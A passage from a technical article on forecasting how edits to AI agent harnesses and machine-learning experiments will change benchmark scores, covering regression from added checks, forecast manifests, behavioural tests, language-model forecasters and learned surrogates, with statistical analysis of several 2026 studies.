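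Zhao and colleagues read the logs of tasks that had gone from pass to fail and attributed 87.1% of these failures to new checks, constraints or reminders in the harness. SWT-Bench requires a patch containing tests and SWE-bench requires a fix to the source code, so a check that enforces one requirement will block patches that meet the other. Many of the breaks in He's prompt experiments similarly came from answers that were too long or in the wrong format.

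A forecaster can look for breaks like these by asking which currently passing tasks each new check would reject. This method only works for tasks the forecaster knows about. Most conflicts within a single benchmark are likely to be less obvious than those caused by a switch between benchmarks, which is an extreme case.

### When the gains don't add up

An edit's effect can also depend on the edits already in place. Lin and colleagues took four parts of the final harness and added each one separately to the starting harness:

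| Harness | All 89 tasks | Change (points) | 30 hard tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting harness | 69.7% | | 51.7% |
| Memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
| Tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
| Full harness | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. Part of the shortfall comes from the system prompt, which lowered the score by 2.3 points when added alone and so brings the sum down to 8.8. The remaining 1.5 points could easily be noise, because about 11 of the 89 tasks changed in a typical round, which implies a standard error of roughly 3.7 points on a single comparison. The prompt's loss is also smaller than that.

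On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by 10 points, though that is a difference of only three tasks. According to Lin and colleagues, the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so together they make it spend its limited time on repeated checks. If so, an editing agent that considers each edit separately will miss the tasks that break as a result, because no single edit breaks them.

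Testing each edit separately doesn't solve this either. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejects an edit if any previously solved task regresses, where a task counts as solved if at least one of two attempts passes. On one benchmark, the system accepted five similar edits in a row, and then a sixth lowered the score by 14.0%. *HarnessX* attributes the drop to interactions that built up but stayed too small for the rule to detect.

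A rule like that could miss a gradual decline. If the chance of solving a task falls from 90% to 60% per attempt, the agent will still pass at least once in two attempts 84% of the time. One remedy is to compare the current harness every few rounds with a version from several edits earlier, using more attempts per task.

### Storing forecasts with their outcomes

In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep a record of forecasts and their outcomes so that editing can continue after the benchmark or model changes. The record groups edits by the problem they address, such as an agent declaring a task finished too early. For each edit, it lists the files changed, the benchmark, the round, the expected fixes, and which of those fixes happened. The agent that proposes edits and the agent that chooses among them both read the entire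 record.

The record has no field for tasks at risk, so no one can use it to learn to predict which tasks a change will break. It also omits the candidates that the system didn't choose, so it can't provide a base rate for new proposals.

In the main experiment, Yu and colleagues ran ten independent editing runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They then continued each run on Terminal-Bench 4, a much harder benchmark, once with the record and once without. The average held-out score rose from 18.4% to 21.7% with the record and to 19.3% without it. The difference of 2.36 points (95% interval 1.05 to 3.68) amounts to about four more successes in 165 attempts at 33 tasks. The run with the record finished with the higher score in 9 of the 10 pairs. The interval accounts for variation between editing runs but not for the choice of tasks, so other tasks could give a different result.

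The full record also scored higher than one that contained only the descriptions of problems, by 0.2 to 6.1 points, in all ten settings across coding, text classification, office work and engineering design. Each result came from a single run. The reduced record lacked the edits and outcomes as well as the forecasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of stored forecasts.

The forecasts were often wrong. In the three problem records that Yu and colleagues present as case studies, 6 of 18 expected fixes happened, with 5 of 10 on the easier benchmark and 1 of 8 on the harder one. Three case studies are not a fair sample, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a success rate on easier tasks will hold on harder ones.

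In one record, an agent stopped at the first valid solution when it should have looked for a better one. The editing agent twice expected its edit to fix the same two tasks. Neither edit fixed either task, although the system adopted both edits. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit on Terminal-Bench, where sensible edits left the same group of hard tasks unsolved. Much of the knowledge those edits saved only helped the agent finish tasks it could already solve. A forecaster should have a specific reason to expect a fix for a task that has failed in every earlier round.

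### A filled-in manifest

Suppose someone had written a manifest for the edit in the earlier worked example, which fixed 11 of 40 failing tasks and broke 7 of 60 passing ones. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure evidence | In tasks 12, 31, 47 and 58, the agent reported success after its last test command had timed out. |
| Inferred cause | The shell tool returns empty output after a timeout, and the agent takes this to mean that the tests passed. |
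| Edit | Return an explicit timeout error and let the agent set a longer limit. |
| File | `run_shell.py` |
| Expected behaviour | After a timeout, the agent reruns the command or reports the failure. |
| Expected fixes | Tasks 12, 31, 47, 58, 63 and 70 |
| Tasks at risk | Tasks 5, 22 and 80, which already use nearly all their time |
| Refuted if | Fewer than four of the six expected fixes happen. |
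| Rollback | Restore the previous version of `run_shell.py`. |

In the test, four of the six expected fixes happen, and one of the three tasks at risk breaks. The scores are:

fix precision = 4/6 = 67%, fix recall = 4/11 = 36%

break precision = 1/3 = 33%, break recall = 1/7 = 14%

Six random picks from the 40 failing tasks would include at least four real fixes only about 4% of the time, so the list of expected fixes is good evidence of real insight. Three random picks from the 60 passing tasks would include at least one break 32% of the time, so the list of tasks at risk is very weak evidence of it. The forecast net gain of 3 tasks was close to the actual gain of 4, even though the manifest omitted seven fixes and six breaks. Rerunning those 13 tasks on both versions would help separate side effects of the edit from noise.

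A list like this doesn't distinguish a near-certain fix from an unlikely one. Attaching a probability to each task does, and some systems use these probabilities to decide whether to revise an edit before testing it.

### What behavioural tests add

An edit may produce the expected fixes, but not for the stated reason. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend testing specific behaviours as well as final results. They complain that teams often see a benchmark score move by a few points without knowing why. In their example, a test prompts the agent for the current weather and checks that it calls the web-search tool instead of answering from memory.

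For the manifest above, a behavioural test could run a command that is certain to time out and check what the agent does next. This would distinguish two failures that look the same in a total score. If the agent still reports success, the edit didn't produce the intended behaviour. If the agent now reruns the command but the listed tasks keep failing, the inferred cause was wrong or incomplete.

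Behavioural tests can also reveal damage even when the total score rises. Suppose an agent used to run a project's tests before finishing, but after the agent is changed, it often skips them. A behavioural test for that habit would show the loss even if the change fixed enough other tasks to raise the score. The forecaster would also have a reason to list tasks that depend on the habit as at risk.

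These tests are noisy too, so Mullen and Gunderman advise running them in batches and tracking pass rates instead of blocking an edit after one failure. They suggest strict checks on tool calls only for simple tasks, because an agent may complete a complex task correctly in an unexpected way. Their advice comes from practice, and they give no figures for how many breaks such tests catch. They also recommend keeping the full benchmark, since an agent can behave as intended at every tested step and still fail the task.

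## Asking a language model how much a change will help

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the same agent read reports on the failed tasks, wrote each edit, and forecast its effect. A developer can also get a forecast with much less information, by describing a change to a language model, showing it the current code and score, and asking it to predict the new score. Most tests of this method use changes to machine-learning code, such as a new input feature or a different training setting. Their results may not apply to edits of an agent's prompts or tools, because the effect of those edits depends on how another language model responds to them.

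### What to ask for and what to show

The forecaster can pick the better of two candidates or predict a number for each. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked for a choice between two programs and a confidence from 0 to 1. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked for the new score. A choice doesn't show how far apart the candidates are, and it shows whether a candidate beats the incumbent only if the incumbent is one of the two. Ranking 16 candidates by comparing every pair takes 120 questions, while predicting a score for each takes 16.

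"How much will this help?" could mean the typical result, the average or the best case, so a request for a number has to define it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that defines the number as the median gain of one specified run, not a best case or a confidence score. Suppose a change gains 1 point four times in five and loses 10 points otherwise. Its median gain is +1, but its average gain is −1.2. The median is a good guide to what one test will show, but the average is more useful to someone who might adopt the change untested.

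The same prompt tells the model not to infer anything from the order or labels of past experiments. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues told the models proposing ideas not to estimate an idea's effect in its description, because the forecaster could otherwise repeat the proposer's optimistic estimate.

The prompt can contain the idea in words, the code diff (the lines the change adds and removes), and a description of the data. Forecasting from the idea alone takes the least work, because nobody has to write the code first.

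### Forecasts of 269 experiments

Bansal and colleagues used eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. The tasks include recognising dog breeds, flagging toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they chose a working program that would place near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight Kimi K3) each proposed four ideas for changing that program, then two follow-up ideas for each of the four results. This gave 12 ideas per model for each task, or 288 in total. Each model implemented its own ideas and ran each one once, for at most 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas because the run failed or a forecaster gave no usable answer, and analysed the other 269.

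Five models, all at their highest reasoning setting, then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and score, the idea and the diff. The tasks use different metrics, so Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the measured changes on that task.

| Forecaster | R² | Fitted slope | Correct direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
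| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation, and the best forecaster's predictions accounted for about half the variation in results. Part of the rest must be training noise, but nobody ran any idea twice to measure it, so it isn't clear how high a perfect forecaster would have scored.

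One of the successes was on a task about requests for free pizza on Reddit, where Fable 5.1 proposed a feature recording whether the data named a giver. Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 2.96σ, close to the measured gain of 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 forecast a loss of 0.54σ. The feature probably reveals the answer, since a request with a named giver is one that somebody granted. Opus 5.5 was badly wrong about a proposal to make one setting in the dog-breed program ten times stricter, forecasting a loss of 1.29σ when the change gained 1.00σ.

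Bansal and colleagues regressed the forecast on the measured change, the reverse of the slope defined earlier, so their slopes mean something different. When an idea gained 2σ, Opus 5.5 forecast about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. All five models underestimated the largest changes, but this is no reason to scale their forecasts up. Even forecasts that needed no scaling would have a slope of only 0.49 on this plot if their R² were 0.49.

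The accuracy on direction is less impressive than it looks, given how the ideas came about. To get a wide range of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking like honest proposals. Averaged over the three proposers, about 67% of the ideas meant to improve the score did so, and 19% of those meant to worsen it improved it instead. Always answering "worse" would therefore be right about 57% of the time. Guessing from the proposer's intention alone would be right about 74% of the time, which is better than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 and not far behind GPT-6 Astra.

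In an ordinary improvement loop, every idea is meant to help. For such ideas, always answering "better" would be right 67% of the time on these tasks, and 88% of the time when the ideas come from Fable 5.1. A forecaster's 82% accuracy on the mixed set doesn't show that it can do better than always answering "better" in an ordinary loop.

The mix probably raises R² too. If the average results of the two halves were one σ apart (an invented figure), that difference alone would account for a quarter of the variance. A forecaster with an overall R² of 0.49 that left the same amount of variance unexplained in each half would then have an R² of 1 − 0.51/0.75 = 0.32 among the ideas meant to help.

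Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Some of this variation is chance, because each task has only about 34 ideas and one extreme result like the pizza feature can largely determine a squared correlation. Still, the pooled figure may not apply to a new task.

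The models' forecasts did not noticeably favour their own ideas. Bansal and colleagues measured how far each model's forecast for an idea lay above that model's fitted line, and compared this with the other four models' figures for the same idea. The three models that proposed ideas favoured their own by 0.01σ on average (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). This matters because the same model often both proposes and judges changes.

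### Choosing between two programs

Zheng and colleagues collected programs that two research agents had written for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They kept 895 of them, paired programs for the same task, and removed pairs whose results were too close to rank, which left 18,438 pairs. They gave each language model both programs, the task and a report on the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode picked the better program 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program scored 50.8%.

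If forecasts and results were normally distributed, 61.5% would correspond to an R² of about 0.12, close to Kimi K3's 0.13. The comparison is loose because these were whole programs rather than single changes, and the two models date from late 2025.

Running both programs and comparing their scores on their own validation data identified the one that did better on the hidden test 72.2% of the time. The forecast improved on a coin toss by about half as much, but it took seconds, while a run can take hours.

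Zheng and colleagues also asked the model to rank lists of up to five programs. It picked the best program 61.3% of the time from two programs and 31.1% of the time from five, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing. Its advantage over chance stayed at about 10 or 11 points and the rank correlation stayed between 0.22 and 0.25, so the model was about equally weak at every length. Zheng and colleagues, however, take the drop in accuracy as a sign that the model can't rank longer lists.

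Accuracy rose with the model's stated confidence, so the confidence is useful for deciding which choices to act on. Zheng and colleagues also call the confidence well calibrated, which is a stronger claim. A model that is right 58% of the time when it states 70%, and 68% of the time when it states 90%, is also more accurate when it is more confident, but it is overconfident at both levels. A simple check is to compare average confidence with accuracy, since a calibrated model with 61.5% accuracy should state an average confidence of about 61.5%.

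### What more reasoning and context add

Strong models generally predict better when they reason more. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, but barely changed it for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The gain was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5. In the pairwise test, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55.9% when it answered directly and 61.3% when it reasoned first.

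Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that more reasoning had a smaller effect. They asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the gain from each of 160 changes to the training of a small language model. The rank correlation between forecast and measured gains was 0.61 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.65 at the highest. Giving the model records of past experiments raised it to 0.89. The choice of model also mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Without past records, the correlations for the 13 models they compared ranged from −0.36, which is worse than a random order would achieve, to 0.62.

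The evidence on code diffs is weaker. Removing the diff lowered R² for the three strongest models in Bansal and colleagues' test and made little difference to the other two. Adding a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Of these differences, only Opus 5.5's total improvement from seeing the idea alone to seeing everything was larger than the error bars.

A written description of a change can be enough for a forecast if it is specific. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implemented the same 66 ideas. The two results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of the ideas, and identical for 25. The large differences occurred when an idea left a choice unspecified, such as which extra data to use, or when one implementation failed. So a developer can forecast from descriptions first and write code only for the promising ideas, as long as each description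 gives the exact settings.

A written interpretation of the data seems to help more than raw numbers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write a script to profile each dataset, ran the script, and had GPT-5.1 turn the output into a report. A report might include, for instance, the observation that accuracy is a poor metric because 8.5% of the examples are positive. Forecasters who saw only the task and the code were right 56.7% of the time. Adding sample rows made no significant difference, adding the script's statistics raised forecasting accuracy to 59.0%, and the written report raised it to 61.3%. A report on irrelevant data left it at 56.8%, so the benefit came from the report's content, not the longer prompt.

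### TasteVal's comparison with naive forecasts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares a model's forecasts with those of someone who expects the next score to resemble the last one. None of the results so far include this comparison. In the TasteVal benchmark, one agent designs machine-learning experiments and a second agent carries them out. The forecasting test used 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. Each forecaster read the task, the planned experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then predicted the new validation score.

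Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in that run:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average earlier change

The researchers capped each error at 2, so that a few large misses couldn't dominate, and averaged the results. Always predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate the noise, they reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Because of this noise, even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would have had an error of about 0.211.

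The best models closed half the gap between the last-score forecast and this noise floor, reaching an error of about 0.41. Measured from the better of the two naive forecasts, they closed about 43% of the gap. They may be somewhat closer to the limit than this suggests, because the floor excludes the noise from different ways of coding the same experiment. But they had at least two earlier scores from the same run to work from, so the result is little evidence of how well they would forecast the first change to a new system.

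The error on this test has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030.

### How much of the best gain a forecast captures

Suppose a developer can test only one candidate and picks the one with the highest forecast. Bansal and colleagues point out that, in a simple Gaussian model, this candidate's gain over the average candidate is on average √R² times the best candidate's.

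To see why, express forecasts and gains in standard deviations from their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. If both are normally distributed, then

expected gain, given forecast f = r × f

Let m be the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest forecast is m on average, so the candidate with that forecast gains r × m on average. The best candidate gains m on average. The ratio of the first gain to the second is r, or √R², whatever the number of candidates.

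For Opus 5.5, √0.49 = 0.70, so its first choice would get 70% of the best gain. Kimi K3's first choice would get 36%. With 16 candidates, m is about 1.77. If the gains average zero and have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best candidate would gain 7.1 points and Opus 5.5's first choice would gain 4.9.

The formula measures gains from the average candidate, which matters when most changes hurt. If the average candidate loses 2 points, the best one gains 5.1 points over the incumbent and the first choice gains 2.9, only 58% as much. The problem with the mixed set also affects the formula. With an R² of 0.32, the first choice would get 57% of the best gain instead of 70%.

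### How many candidates to test

Testing the first few candidates in the queue yields a much larger gain than testing only one. The table extends the same Gaussian model to 16 candidates. It gives the approximate gain of the best candidate tested, as a share of the best gain among all 16, assuming each test measures the gain exactly.

| Tests run | Random order | R² = 0.13 | R² = 0.32 | R² = 0.49 |
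| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 36% | 57% | 70% |
| 2 | 32% | 61% | 77% | 85% |
| 3 | 48% | 73% | 85% | 91% |
| 4 | 58% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 66% | 85% | 93% | 96% |
| 8 | 81% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

How many tests to run depends on what a test costs and what a point is worth. If a test costs 350 dollars and each extra point is worth 1,000 dollars, another test is worth running if it adds more than 0.35 points to the expected gain. With an average gain of zero, a standard deviation of 4 points and an R² of 0.32, the expected gain is 4.0 points after one test, 5.4 after two, 6.0 after three and 6.3 after four. The third test adds about 0.6 points and the fourth about 0.33, so the developer should stop at three.

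If the candidates are tested in random order, the same rule leads to six tests and an expected gain of 5.1 points. Using the forecast saves 1,050 dollars in tests and adds almost a point to the expected gain. Real tests are noisy, so all these gains would be smaller. In the earlier example with 11 fixes and 7 breaks, a 60-task test would have had a standard error of about 5.5 points, which is too large for choosing reliably among three candidates a few points apart.

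Wang and colleagues tried this with real experiments, repeatedly choosing 3 of 16 candidates. They measured the loss, which is the gap between the best of the 16 and the best of the 3 chosen. The table shows how much Opus 5's forecasts, made without past records, reduced the loss compared with choosing at random.

| Type of experiment | Rank correlation | Reduction in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small language model | 0.62 | 79% |
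| Training a diffusion language model | 0.46 | 71% |
| Teaching a small model mathematics from a larger one | 0.43 | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 47% |
| Speeding up a model's responses | 0.54 | 16% |

The last row shows that a forecaster can order most of a list correctly and still miss the one candidate that matters. In the Gaussian model, a correlation of 0.54 would cut the loss by about two-thirds.

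Ranking changes by median gain has a related weakness. A change with a 20% chance of gaining 10 points, and no effect otherwise, has a median gain of zero, so it would rank near the bottom. But a developer who tests the change before adopting it loses only the resources spent on the test if it fails, so it makes sense to also ask the forecaster for the chance of a large gain.

### Agents that forecast before they test

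Zheng and colleagues built an agent, ForeAgent, that works this way. It extends AIDE, an existing agent that improves a program by repeatedly editing and running it. At each improvement step, ForeAgent writes ten candidates, compares them in pairs, and acts only on choices with a confidence of at least 0.7. It then runs the top candidate and uses the result in the next step.

Both agents had 12 hours on each of five scientific tasks and ran three times per task. On average, AIDE beat 69.5% of the human contestants and ForeAgent beat 73.9%. ForeAgent also reached AIDE's level in about a sixth of the time. But about four-fifths of the difference in average score came from one task, spotting cacti in aerial photographs, where AIDE's results varied a lot. On two of the other tasks, AIDE already beat at least 99% of contestants, so there was almost no room for improvement.

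The share of edits that improved the hidden test score rose from 30% with AIDE to 53% with ForeAgent. This is better evidence that the forecasts helped, though the share also varied between runs. A version of ForeAgent that ran the top two candidates at each step did worse, beating 64.2% of contestants. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the validation scores. With so few runs, it could also be luck, and the result isn't a strong argument against testing more than one candidate.

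In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) also used a language model to choose which candidates an agent should run. The agent's average score on a benchmark of machine-learning research rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. Both versions matched the original agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

In both systems the agent still runs the candidates it selects. Skipping that step would be risky even with a good forecaster. In the example with 16 candidates and an R² of 0.32, the top-ranked change has about a one-in-eight chance of making the system worse. Someone who adopted ten such changes without testing them would have about a 75% chance of adopting at least one that was harmful. These figures also assume that every candidate runs, but many fail to run.

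Only testing can also show whether the forecasts are still accurate. Ji and Ding, whose system *Rehearse* ranks candidates and trains only the top one, warn that a loop's judgment can become more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate. A system that tests only its top-ranked candidates gets no results for the ones it rejects. Occasionally testing a randomly chosen low-ranked candidate would show how many good changes the forecaster rejects.

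## Forecasters that learn from past changes

A language model with no record of a system has to forecast from general knowledge. A log of past changes shows how that system responded to them, and a forecaster can learn from the log in four main ways.

The simplest method is to put the records of past changes in a language model's prompt, as Xie and colleagues do with their archive of earlier edits. This takes no training and can work with a few dozen records, but each forecast takes more compute as the records accumulate.

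A developer can also have a model condense the log into written rules, such as "new checks tend to break tasks that are short of time". Rules are short and easy to inspect, but they lose details like the settings under which a change worked. Wang and colleagues mention two agent systems, Reflexion and ExpeL, that store lessons from experience in a similar way. Both systems use the lessons to guide an agent's actions, so their results provide little evidence about forecasting.

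With thousands of records, the developer can fine-tune a model on pairs of changes and outcomes. The model then needs no records in its prompt, but it may need retraining when the system changes.

The last option is a statistical surrogate, a formula used in place of the real test. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past changes most similar to the new one and uses their median gain as the prediction. Ridge regression gives each feature of a change a weight and penalises large weights, so that a few odd records can't dominate the result. A surrogate can work with tens or hundreds of records, but someone must first turn each change into numbers, for example by counting the words in its code.

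### Learning from published research ideas

An early test of fine-tuning used published papers instead of an agent's log. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to pick which of two research ideas won on more benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. The system also searched older papers for related results. The model saw each test pair in both orders, and its answer counted as correct only if it picked the better idea both times.

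The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 before training. That 52% may reflect some skill, because a model that guessed independently for each order would score only 25% under this rule. Wen and colleagues, however, describe untrained models as no better than random guessing.

Twenty-five researchers judged the same 45 pairs as the system, with five researchers on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The answers of the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were known, were right on 27. With so few pairs, the system's accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so its lead over the best researchers could easily be luck, and its lead over the majority vote is only suggestive.

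The test closest to forecasting a change used 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, each paired with the baseline it was meant to beat. Other researchers had already implemented the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system was right on 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't say how many of the ideas beat their baselines. If 21 or more failed, always picking the baseline would have done at least as well as the system.

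The system may also have relied partly on surface features. Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might distinguish the ideas the system preferred, such as being more specialised. Across 289 such features, the system's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% on the other pairs. Some of that gap may be legitimate if, for example, specialised ideas tend to work better.

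In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn a similar task. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language processing and trained models with 8 billion parameters on 10,619 of them. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score under the same two-order rule from 20.1% to 77.1%. The much larger GPT-5, which was not trained on the pairs, scored 61.1%.

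The trained model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis, the trained model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. These pairs were harder because they included near-ties, which the main test left out. GPT-5 scored 15 points lower than on the main test, but the trained model scored 31 points lower, so about half of its drop was probably because its training didn't carry over to other fields.

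Mule and colleagues also trained versions that explain their choices. The version that did best on the other fields often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was more recent when neither description had a date. It also did best on Wen and colleagues' test set, with 67.5%, though the system Wen and colleagues trained had reached 77%. A fairly accurate forecaster can give poor explanations, so reading them is a weak way to check a forecaster.

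Published papers mostly report new methods that worked, while an agent's log of its edits can include every failure.

### Putting past experiments in the prompt

An earlier design, *AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024), splits an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. Modules obtained from 16 published agents can be combined in 1,050 ways. A language model reads descriptions of the modules and the scores of combinations already tested, then predicts the score of a new combination.

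A full test of a simple agent on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, cost about 60 dollars, while a forecast cost about 0.025% of that, or roughly 1.5 cents. Shang and colleagues report that predicted scores closely matched actual ones for random combinations of existing modules. A formula that adds up each module's average effect would be a good baseline, because it might predict scores nearly as well. When the system writes a new module, it skips the forecast and runs a real test, since the log has no results for that module.

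Wang and colleagues tested the same approach on a much larger scale, with 2,653 experiments that took about 172,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The experiments came from nine environments, each with its own model, starting recipe and test. The record of each experiment contains the change to the recipe and the resulting gain. Claude Opus 5 forecast the gains from new changes, first without records and then with records from the same environment in its prompt. The table shows the rank correlation between forecast and measured gains.

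| Type of experiment | Records | Opus 5, no records | Nearest neighbour | Ridge | Opus 5 with records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training a small language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
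| Speeding up a model's responses | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Giving the language model records of past changes raised its average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 (a rise of 0.27 before rounding). Ridge regression, which had the same records but no general knowledge, averaged 0.60. Even 34 records helped the language model, but were too few for the nearest-neighbour method to match it.

The average error in the mathematics experiments also fell, from 1.58 percentage points to 0.91. When Wang and colleagues retrained the unchanged recipe 21 times, its score had a standard deviation of 0.59 points. If the changed recipes are equally noisy, even someone who knew every true gain would be off by about 0.47 points on average. On that assumption, the records removed about 60% of the avoidable error.

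When Opus 5 chose 3 of 16 candidates, records of past changes reduced its loss from missing the best candidate by a further 58% on average. The nearest-neighbour method still made better choices than Opus 5 when the goal was to speed up responses, although its overall ranking was worse.

A new system has no log of its own, so Wang and colleagues also tried records from other environments. They used five environments that each train a small language model from scratch. For each one, Opus 5 read 244 records from the other four and forecast the effects of 71 changes. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The correlation rose in all five environments, but in two the 95% interval for the improvement included zero.

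The two surrogates did worse with these records than Opus 5 did with none, averaging 0.36 and 0.25. For example, changes involving Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, had helped in several environments. The nearest-neighbour method therefore predicted that a Muon variant would improve the result in the Nanochat environment by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text. But Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had forecast that it would get worse by 0.035. A log from another system is useful only if the forecaster can tell which differences between the systems matter. The five environments were also closely related, so these results don't show that records of training experiments would help with edits to an agent's prompts.

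The last experiment measured how much records help over a longer search. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and the forecaster chose three to test, for 24 tests in total. Starting with 244 records from the same environment increased the best gain found by 15.8% over starting with none. Records from other environments increased it by 11.6%. The forecaster that started with no records also learned from its own tests, so these figures measure the benefit of having records at the start.

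These percentages are averages over five searches, each of which drew 128 changes from the same pool of 231. Any two searches shared about 71 changes on average, so the five results are less independent than they look. At the average processor time per experiment in that environment, 244 records took about 4,400 processor-hours, roughly ten times as much as the 24 tests in a search. A 16% larger gain wouldn't justify running those experiments just to build a log, but it is a good reason to keep the results of experiments that someone has already run.

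### Predicting what a program will print

A predicted score does not help repair a program that will crash. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print. They used 497,056 logged runs from the agent AIDE on 17 MLE-bench tasks, including the roughly 52% that crashed and the 7% that ran out of time.

The model reads the program, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the type of error, if any, then the printed output, the validation score and whether the program will produce a file to submit. Ko and colleagues tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks and compared it with an untrained model and with three simple rules that copy past records.

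| Forecaster | Printed output | Error type | Score within 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, untrained | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Typical result for the task and stage | | 34.2% | 55.2% |
| Result of the most similar program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Result of the parent program | 22.3% | 34.2% | 48.8% |

Copying the most similar program's score worked three times as often as asking the untrained model, because scores on the same task tend to be close. Copying was much worse at predicting errors, since a one-line difference can cause a crash. The trained model's advantage in predicting errors is therefore good evidence that it learned something about how programs behave.

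Its advantage in predicting scores is less useful for judging a small change, because any forecast between 0.855 and 0.945 counts as correct when the true score is 0.90. A forecaster could meet that standard for every program and still be wrong about whether each edit helped.

The model predicted all 161 syntax errors in the test, although such errors made up only 8% of the crashes in its training data. Syntax errors are visible in the program's text, but Python's own parser can also find them almost instantly, so predicting them saves little time. Timeouts are harder to predict because the model has to estimate the running time from the amount of data, the size of the network and the number of training passes. It recognised 62% of the 81 timeouts and interruptions. Each timeout it misses wastes the program's whole time limit.

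Ko and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose which of several candidate programs AIDE should run. On average, AIDE alone beat 45.4% of the human contestants. Five ways of using the forecasts raised this by 1.7 to 6.7 percentage points, but only the largest increase was clearly above zero. In another version, AIDE accepted confident forecasts without running the program, unless the program was forecast to set a new best score. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40%, with little sign of worse results. Some of the improvement might come from the half-million logged runs rather than the trained model, because AIDE alone had no access to the logs and Ko and colleagues did not test it with them.

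### How leakage would show

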